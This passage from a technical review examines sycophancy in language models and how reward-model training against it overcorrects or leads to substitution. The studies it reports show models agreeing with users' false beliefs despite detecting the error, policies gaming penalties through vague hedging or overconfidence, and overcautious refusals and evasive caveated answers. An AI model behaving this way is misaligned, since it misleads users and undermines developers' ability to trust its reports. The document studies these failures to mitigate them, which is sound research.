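On PopQA, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and increased updating by about 10. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, although nobody has established what made PopQA easier. Across all four models and four datasets, training on pressure pairs reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and at least one measure of updating got worse in nine of those 12. Some of the losses were only a few points, and the results have no error bars, so the count of nine probably overstates how often the harm was serious.

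In the other four cases, all with Qwen3-8B, training to resist pressure made the model yield *more* often, though it had rarely yielded before. Ma and colleagues treat these runs as failures, not trade-offs, but the results are a warning to developers who train against a fault without first measuring whether the model has it.

Training on the pressure pairs and evidence pairs together helped a good deal. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of the reduction in yielding and lost none of its updating. But in seven of the 16 cases, at least one measure still improved while another worsened. This may not have been a fair test of joint training, because Ma and colleagues pooled the pairs they had, which for Llama-3.1-8B were 336 pressure pairs and 875 evidence pairs. On AQuA, the combined training raised that model's yielding by 11.1 points, close to the 11.7-point rise from evidence pairs alone.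 The evidence pairs may therefore have outweighed the pressure pairs, and a different ratio might have worked better.

The rejected replies don't seem to be the main cause of the trade-off. When Ma and colleagues trained the models only to imitate the preferred replies, updating still got worse in nine of the 13 cases where yielding fell.

One limitation of the test is that the notes always supported the correct answer. A model that believed every note would get a perfect updating score, even though a false note would easily mislead it.

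### Why the two behaviours move together

Ma and colleagues also identified the 50 neurons in each model most involved in each of the two behaviours. Between 38% and 90% of these neurons were the same for both behaviours, depending on the model and dataset, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. Some of this overlap is unsurprising because they compared both conditions with a conversation that had no second message, so any neuron that responds to follow-up messages in general could appear on both lists.

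Evidence from a different method also supports the link. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two open models, then set those weights to zero. The models deferred less to users and kept nearly all of their general abilities, but they also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when an expert, a textbook or a tool pointed to the right one.

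Larger models show a similar pattern without any editing. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added a suggested answer to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a reliable source. The model had initially answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from the reliable source. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would look far better on a test that measured only deference to users, but it was also much less likely to accept a reliable source's suggestion. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, and so less likely to change them for anyone. That difference can't explain why, within each model, prompts that warned against sycophancy and mentioned only the user also reduced the use of reliable sources.

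These results suggest that deference to a false belief is partly an excess of the useful ability to change an answer when new information arrives. This deference may have less to do with pleasing the user than the word "sycophancy" implies. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the user's false belief influenced them about as much as before.

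*Room to Reconsider* (2026) adds that even a challenge with no information in it can be useful, because it prompts a model to check its work. The study counts both wrong answers corrected and correct answers abandoned after a challenge, and finds that the balance depends on how much the model can write before it answers again. Penalizing every changed answer would also discourage these corrections.

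### When the user knows more than the model

Overcorrection does the most harm when the model is wrong and the user is right. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that models had initially answered incorrectly. They added "I think the answer is ..., I am not sure" with the correct answer filled in, and counted how often the model accepted it.

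The table gives these acceptance rates for two of the three models they tested, along with accuracy when the user suggested something false. SMART, their own method, searches through possible chains of reasoning and rewards each step that makes the model more certain of the correct answer.

| Method | Mistral-7B: correct suggestions accepted | Mistral-7B: accuracy despite false suggestions | Qwen2.5-7B: correct suggestions accepted | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy despite false suggestions |
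|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 60.9% | 9.3% | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Fine-tuning against sycophancy | 27.4% | 23.8% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the final answer | 35.9% | 31.4% | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| SMART | 64.8% | 42.6% | 79.6% | 50.3% |

Three models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4%, 35.2% (LLaMA2-7B) and 46.7% of correct suggestions. The published comparison has no untreated model, so we can't tell exactly how much the fine-tuning reduced acceptance. The nearest substitute is the step-by-step prompt, which involved no training. Models given that prompt accepted most suggestions, correct or not. SMART did well at both accepting correct suggestions and resisting incorrect ones, which is good evidence that a policy can do both.

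One-sided training data may not explain the low acceptance rates. Beigi and colleagues took their fine-tuning method from *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), whose data include users who are right. Wei and colleagues generated true and false claims from public datasets, added a user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the model to give the correct verdict either way. They wanted the model to learn that a claim's truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion. They removed every claim that the model couldn't already judge correctly, because otherwise it might have learned to agree or disagree at random.

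Training of this kind doesn't teach a model to use a user's opinion when the user is right and the model is wrong. In the training data, the user's opinion gave no information about the correct answer, and the model could answer without it. If the model ignores the user on a question it gets wrong, it keeps the wrong answer. This would explain why acceptance rates were low even though the data were balanced. Wei and colleagues didn't check whether their trained models could agree with correct statements, because in preliminary tests the models, especially small ones, couldn't reliably recognise correct sums.

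Bayes' rule shows how much an unsupported opinion should count. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 70% confident in its own. A user who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, gives the other one. The odds that the user is right are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 1.7

which is a probability of 63%. The model should therefore lean towards the user's answer, even though the user has offered no argument. If the model had been 95% confident, the probability would be only 17%, and it should keep its answer. If the user's opinion were no better than a coin toss, the model should never change its mind.

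In this example, a model that was 70% confident and followed the user would still be wrong 37% of the time. The test by Ma and colleagues would count each of those cases as unsupported yielding, and the right training label is unclear. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct. This standard is fairer but harder to turn into preference pairs, because the developer would have to estimate how confident the model was and how reliable its users are.

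### Pairs in which agreeing is right

Balanced pairs remain the obvious first step. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built them from trivia questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer:

| The user writes | Better reply | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "I believe the answer is [incorrect]. Am I correct?" | Disagrees and corrects | Agrees |
| "I believe the answer is [correct]. Am I correct?" | Agrees | Disagrees wrongly |

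Pandey included the second kind so that the model wouldn't learn to disagree every time. A fixed penalty can't fit both rows, as with the balanced pairs for caveats.

DPO on 1,000 of these pairs reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A control run used the same prompts but randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies, to separate the effect of the preferences from that of training in general. Balanced data can therefore greatly reduce agreement with users who are wrong. But these rates cover only those users, so they don't measure how often the trained models agreed with users who were right.

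Pandey's other results suggest why the approach could work. In 12 open models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between words) that are most active when a model judges an isolated statement false are also active when a user states a false belief. When Pandey silenced these heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, but accuracy on isolated statements hardly changed. The models apparently detected the error and often agreed anyway. If a reward model has a similar signal, balanced pairs could train it to use that signal, whereas one-sided negatives would let it penalise agreement without using the signal.

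All of these studies trained, prompted or edited a model that writes answers, and none trained a reward model, so applying their results to reward data requires an inference. That inference is fairly strong for the DPO results, because DPO applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the same kind of pairs used to train reward models. A reward model has an easier task in one respect, since it compares finished answers and doesn't have to write them. It might distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong more easily, or it might learn a crude rule that a policy trained against it then exploits.

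The trivia pairs also cover only some of the cases a reward model would need to be trained on. They contain no evidence, no earlier answer to defend and no questions on which the user knows more than the model. A fuller set would include conversations where the assistant's first answer was wrong and the user gives a good reason to change it, with a reply that repeats the mistake as the rejected option. It would also need similar conversations where the user's reason is bad, so that the reward model doesn't learn to favor replies that accept anything that looks like evidence.

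The test set has to be able to detect too much disagreement as well as too little. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, propose a score that can do this:

score = log₁₀(share of "yes" answers when the user suggests yes / share of "yes" answers when the user suggests no)

A positive score means the model follows the user's suggestion, zero means the suggestion has no effect, and a negative score means the model leans the other way. On debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35 when the user sounded certain, which is roughly equivalent to answering yes less than half as often when the user was sure of yes as when the user was sure of no. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it disagree even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when prompted to consider what it would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. Its score stayed close to zero, and it still responded to real evidence.

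### Earned praise and emotional support

Praise can also be right or wrong. If a student asks for comments on an essay, "Your second paragraph states the argument clearly, so keep it" tells the student what not to change. "What a wonderful essay!" is less useful, and it is misleading if the essay is poor. A reward model that penalized both kinds of praise would push the policy towards feedback that lists only faults.

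Praise is informative only if good work gets it more often than bad work. Suppose half of all essays are good, and an assistant praises 90% of the good ones and 80% of the weak ones. A student who receives praise can conclude only that the essay has a 53% chance of being good. Now suppose a fixed penalty divides the odds of praise by eight:

| | Good essays praised | Weak essays praised | Chance that a praised essay is good |
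|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Same penalty on all praise | 53% | 33% | 61% |
| Same penalty on unearned praise only | 90% | 33% | 73% |

The uniform penalty makes praise a little more informative, but nearly half of the good essays no longer get any. The selective penalty makes praise more informative than that and leaves more of the good essays with praise. To train a reward model to apply the selective penalty, a developer could use the same comment with different essays. "Your argument is easy to follow" would be part of the preferred answer for a clear essay and part of the rejected answer for a muddled one.

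For emotional support, the relevant distinction is between sympathy and factual reassurance. Suppose someone writes that their dog has died and that they feel guilty for not calling the vet sooner. There is no reason to penalise "I'm so sorry, that sounds very painful", because it endorses no factual claim. "You couldn't have done anything" is a factual claim that may be false. A reply can be kind without it, for example by saying that many owners miss the early signs. A developer who treats both sentences as flattery would remove the sympathy along with the reassurance.

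Users notice when an assistant becomes less warm. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users. Later that month it made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore corrected in both directions within a few months of the GPT-4o episode, but this doesn't show that a penalty on sycophancy made GPT-5 colder, since much else had changed. "Good question" is also the sort of phrase that a rewriter would add to an answer to make a flattering negative example.

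It isn't clear how closely warmth and deference are connected. Ma and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. However, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that factual deference shares a mechanism with excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's judgments. Both findings could be true, because training for warmth might teach a model several separate habits at once. If the habits are separate, a developer could reduce agreement with false beliefs without making the assistant colder, but would need different training pairs and separate tests for each habit.

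### Should a reward model match human preferences?

Calling a reward model overcorrected assumes that there is a correct level of agreement, and people disagree about what that level is. One view is that a reward model's preferences should match people's. The miscalibration measure that Bharadwaj and colleagues used is based on this view. People in their study chose agreeable answers about half the time, so by this standard a reward model that nearly always rejects such answers is overcorrected.

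This view is most persuasive for questions that have no factual answer. A user who asks whether modern art is lazy may reasonably want a sympathetic reply. A developer who treats that sympathy as a fault replaces the user's taste with their own. The complaints about GPT-5 show that users don't always share the developer's taste.

The other view is that a reward model should favour accuracy even when people prefer agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters sometimes chose persuasive falsehoods over corrections, and the users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release seemed to like it. A reward model that matched these preferences perfectly would reproduce the sycophancy.

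Much of the disagreement is about why people prefer an agreeable answer. Someone who chooses a false answer because it sounds convincing has made a mistake and would probably choose differently after learning the truth, whereas preferring a friendly opening to a blunt one isn't a mistake that more facts would correct. Developers could test for this by showing raters the correct answer before they vote. Any preference for agreement that disappeared would be an error in the labels, while the rest would be a better guide to what people want.

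Matching "the human rate" also requires choosing which humans to match. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly disfavoured it. Neither group is obviously the right standard for an assistant that a distressed person might consult about a family dispute.

For plainly false claims, accuracy seems the better target, because few users who ask a factual question want a wrong answer. For tone, human preferences are the better guide, provided the raters aren't the people receiving the praise. The hardest cases lie between these, such as when a user says she is a nurse and is sure about a dose but gives no source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that the weight such a claim deserves depends on the assistant's role and the stakes, and they don't propose a general rule. A developer who writes preference pairs for the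 nurse's question still has to choose a weight, because they must label one answer as better.

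## What the policy does instead when one style is penalised

Negative examples of a style lower the reward only for that style, even when every label is correct. If the reward model also overrates another style, the policy can switch to it and keep most of its reward. A developer who measures only the penalised style would count this as a success. One experiment seems to have produced such a shift after reinforcement learning, but the penalty was on length. The claim that the same happens with agreement, praise, caveats and refusals is mostly inference.

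### Two rewarded styles and one penalty

Suppose a user states a false belief and the policy can give three kinds of answer: a plain correction, open agreement, and a vague reply that takes no position. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, and the strength of optimisation is 4. The developer then trains the reward model on sycophancy negatives, which lower the score for open agreement to −0.5.

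| Answer | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | Penalty on agreement | Penalty on agreement and vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 40% | 2% | 5% | 83% |
| Open agreement | 30% | 68% | 1% | 8% |
| Vague reply | 30% | 30% | 94% | 8% |

Penalising agreement nearly eliminates it, but plain corrections rise only from 2% to 5%. In the ideal policy, the ratio between two kinds of answer depends only on their own starting shares and scores. The penalty therefore leaves the ratio of vague replies to corrections at 18 to 1, and vague replies take nearly all the probability that agreement loses. The amplification theory described earlier can't represent this shift because it sorts answers only into agreeing and correcting ones.

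Two styles can also appear in the same answer, and then penalising one changes how often the other appears only if the two are correlated. A penalty on agreement increases hedging if the policy hedges more when it doesn't agree, but leaves hedging unchanged if the policy hedges equally often whether or not it agrees.

### Why fixed test pairs can't rule it out

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, gave this problem its name and proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can exclude it. In their simplest case, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the developer removes the reward for length. If the three features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, the differences between the policies trained after and before the correction are

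change in confidence = −s · Cov(length, confidence)

change in quality = −s · Cov(length, quality)

where s is the strength of optimisation. The covariances are those in the starting policy's own answers. A benchmark contains other answers, so the same benchmark result is compatible with very different outcomes:

| In the starting policy's answers | Effect of removing the reward for length | Outcome |
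|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse and equally confident | Quality rises | Success |
| Longer answers are better and less confident | Quality falls and confidence rises | Substitution |
| Longer answers are better and equally confident | Quality falls | Overcorrection |

The result holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. The developer can separate the three outcomes by measuring quality and the other styles in the trained policies' answers. Scoring samples from the starting policy can also separate them in principle, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

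Lamparth and colleagues examine a published length correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. Across all answers to a set of prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With two of the reward models, the answers selected after the correction won only about 48% to 49% of comparisons with those selected before it. These losses are small, but they could not be detected from the correlation across all prompts.

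### Twelve policies with a length penalty

To test for substitution in reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, whose weights stayed frozen. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The reward was

reward = r − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

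where r is the reward model's score and tokens are the word pieces that the model writes. With λ = 8, an answer therefore gains 8 points by being 100 tokens shorter. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies at each strength with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

The table gives averages, with 95% intervals in brackets that account for variation between seeds and between test samples. TriviaQA asks open trivia questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. Harmful flips are correct answers that the policy abandoned for wrong ones after the user pushed back.

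| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
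| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Harmful flips | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

At the stronger penalty, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, stated confidence, calibration error and discrimination all exceed the variation between seeds. At the weaker penalty, only the reduction in length clearly does. MMLU accuracy and harmful flips do not change reliably at either strength. The policies trained without a penalty kept their original accuracy and calibration, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

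Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy's answers became shorter but overconfident. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident answers highly. However, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43 mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by only 4. A more cautious description is that the policy got worse at recalling facts and didn't lower its confidence to match. The experiment didn't directly test whether the reward for confidence caused this, and it didn't measure refusals.

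The policy did have other biases to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the same reward model. It tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model rewarded but a strong language-model judge penalised, including invented supporting details.

The experiment gives no evidence that shortening answers makes a policy more sycophantic, but the starting policy already gave in so often that sycophancy had little room to increase. The results support the general mechanism, but the experiment tested only a length penalty, on one policy with one reward model, so it can't show how a policy would respond to a penalty on agreement.

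### Agreement learned from neutral data

A policy can also become more sycophantic when its training data contain no visible sycophancy to penalise. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

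The DPO data contained about 260,000 preference pairs, mostly for ordinary requests. Only 4% of the pairs included multi-turn conversations. A search of these conversations found 11 in which the user corrected a fact and none in which the assistant gave in to a false claim. A language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Judging by its visible content, the data should have discouraged sycophancy.

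Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Under the same challenges, the larger model gave in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

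reward for y = log(probability that the preferred model writes y / probability that the rejected model writes y)

DPO therefore moves the model towards the first writer in every way that the two writers differ, which can include habits that no example shows. After training on these pairs alone, the model gave in more often, 38% of the time. Swapping the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Six other methods that learn from pairs raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, and imitating only the preferred answers raised it to 21%.

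Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the log-ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate fairly well (R² = 0.76). But larger models were often more sycophantic, so the ratio could partly stand for a difference in ability. Two cases in the published results help to separate these explanations, and they disagree:

| Preferred writer | Rejected writer | Trained model gives in | With the labels swapped |
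|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (gives in 46%) | OLMo-2-32B (27%) | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-14B (5%) | Qwen3-4B (7%) | 25% | 7% |

In the first row, preferring the more sycophantic writer raised sycophancy, even though that writer was the smaller model. In the second row, preferring the larger model doubled the sycophancy rate, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic, so the writers' own sycophancy probably isn't the whole explanation.

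The increase also depended on how the user challenged the answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. Even the model trained with swapped labels gave in 82% of the time, so its 0.6% rate against vaguer challenges doesn't show that it resists challenges in general.

The most useful result for developers is that filtering the training data failed. Blank and colleagues used a method that looks for training pairs whose effect resembles an unwanted change in behaviour. Discarding 30,000 pairs this way had removed 63% of a different behaviour, but discarding 60,000 barely reduced sycophancy. The 25,000 supposedly sycophantic pairs found by another method had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full increase in sycophancy. Deleting or rewriting only the visibly sycophantic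 examples would have left nearly all of the signal that caused it.

The study trained policies, but a reward model might also learn to favour whatever distinguishes the two writers, or to penalise text from a rewriter that produced every style negative. The risk is probably small for a set of 500 negatives, because even 10,000 of the Qwen pairs raised OLMo 3's rate by only about 2 points. In a large dataset, a developer can reduce the risk by drawing both preferred and rejected answers from many models. The OLMo 3 pairs built this way raised the rate to 21%, much less than the pairs with two fixed writers did.

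### Which substitutions to expect

The table separates shifts that researchers have observed in trained policies from conjectures based on what reward models are known to favour.

| Penalty on | What the policy may do instead | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Give confident wrong answers | Observed by Lamparth and colleagues, though the cause is uncertain |
| Length | Refuse too cautiously | Observed in examples, without a measured comparison |
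| Agreement | Hedge vaguely | Conjecture |
| Hedging | Sound more certain than it should | Conjecture |
| Open praise | Validate the user more quietly | Conjecture |
| Refusals | Give evasive answers full of caveats | Conjecture |

The evidence on refusals comes from a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, as described by Lamparth and colleagues. Miao and colleagues trained policies with a similar length penalty and found overcautious refusals late in training, but didn't compare their frequency with that of an unpenalised policy. A related shift appeared in a reward model when other researchers changed the weights of preference pairs to improve a benchmark score. Its accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to the new weights, which had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

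A policy that loses reward for endorsing a false belief might switch to vague hedging, such as saying that there are many views on the matter. This avoids the penalty without correcting the belief. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs before any extra training, so a reward model may already favour such replies.

**Penalising hedging may make the policy overconfident.** This conjecture has the strongest indirect support of the four, because many reward models already favour confident wording, even when it leaves out necessary caveats.

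A policy penalised for open praise could switch to quieter validation, dropping "What a brilliant plan!" but still accepting the plan's premises without comment. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, show how hard this would be to notice. They prompted a language model to respond to 948 social situations with quiet compliance, flattery or cautious deference. A judge choosing among five labels recognised 72% of the flattering answers, 49% of the quietly compliant ones and 19% of the cautiously deferential ones, about what guessing would achieve for that last group. The model's internal activations distinguished all three perfectly. The behaviours came from prompts, so the study doesn't show that penalising one leads to another.

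If the reward model penalises refusals of harmless requests, the policy might instead give answers so general and full of caveats that the user still learns nothing. This would look like an improvement in a search for refusal phrases.

Penalties can also have helpful side effects. Jain and colleagues found that the three behaviours share a large component inside the model, so a penalty that reached it could reduce all three. Links between styles may also depend on how researchers measure them. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on endorsement might lengthen answers. But when the same models gave a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdict had no reliable link to the length of their answers.

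### Pooling the negatives

In the example with two rewarded styles, penalising both solved the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried a version of this by training reward models on 1,500 negative examples, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. These were the three styles for which separate training had reduced miscalibration.

| Style | Preference for the styled answer before | After pooled training | People's preference | Miscalibration, separate training | Miscalibration, pooled training |
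|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 45% | 34% | −3.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Jargon | 48% | 23% | 21% | −17.0 points | −15.1 points |
| Vagueness | 61% | 39% | Not given as a figure | −22.7 points | −17.9 points |

Pooling kept most of the benefit with fewer negatives per style, and the three corrections don't seem to have interfered much with one another. But the pool left out sycophancy, and the reported results cover only the included styles, so they don't show whether the reward models came to favour agreeable answers more or less. They also can't show whether pooling prevents substitution, because no policy was trained.

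A pool of training pairs covering agreement, praise, caveats and refusals would prevent the most obvious switches from one of these styles to another. But if every pair were one-sided, blunt, confident correction could become the style with the highest reward, even when users are right or offer good evidence. This is a conjecture, though one-sided training to resist pressure has already made some models less willing to update on evidence. Even a balanced pool would protect only against the styles it covers.

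### Measurements that would catch a substitution

A developer should measure accuracy, length and all four styles in the policy's own answers, before and after reinforcement learning. A developer who measures only the style that the negative examples target can't detect a shift to another style.

| Measure | What to test |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Users who are wrong and users who are right, with challenges that name an alternative answer and challenges that don't |
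| Praise | Good and poor work, counting silent acceptance of a bad premise as well as compliments |
| Caveats | Certain and uncertain claims, needed and needless warnings, and vague answers without any hedging words |
| Refusals | Harmless and harmful requests, counting evasive answers separately |
| Accuracy | Open questions as well as multiple choice, with stated confidence |
| Length | Tokens per answer on every test above |

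The developer needs to compare the new policy with both the starting policy and one trained in the same way with the original reward model, as in the λ = 0 runs, because reinforcement learning changes behaviour even without the negatives. Best-of-N takes less compute and can serve as a first check. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another. The test also needs several seeds. Even with four, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the stronger penalty was 23 points wide, so a moderate shift could easily go unnoticed.

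If training on negatives halves the spread of the reward scores without changing any rankings, accuracy on preference pairs stays the same, but the policy behaves as though the KL penalty had doubled. It may then look less sycophantic only because it has moved less from its starting point. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after training on negatives would show whether the spread had shrunk.

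If quality falls, the developer can repeat the run with weaker penalties. If quality improves with one of them, the original penalty was too strong. If none of them helps, the penalty is probably removing something useful along with the unwanted style, and the developer needs different pairs.
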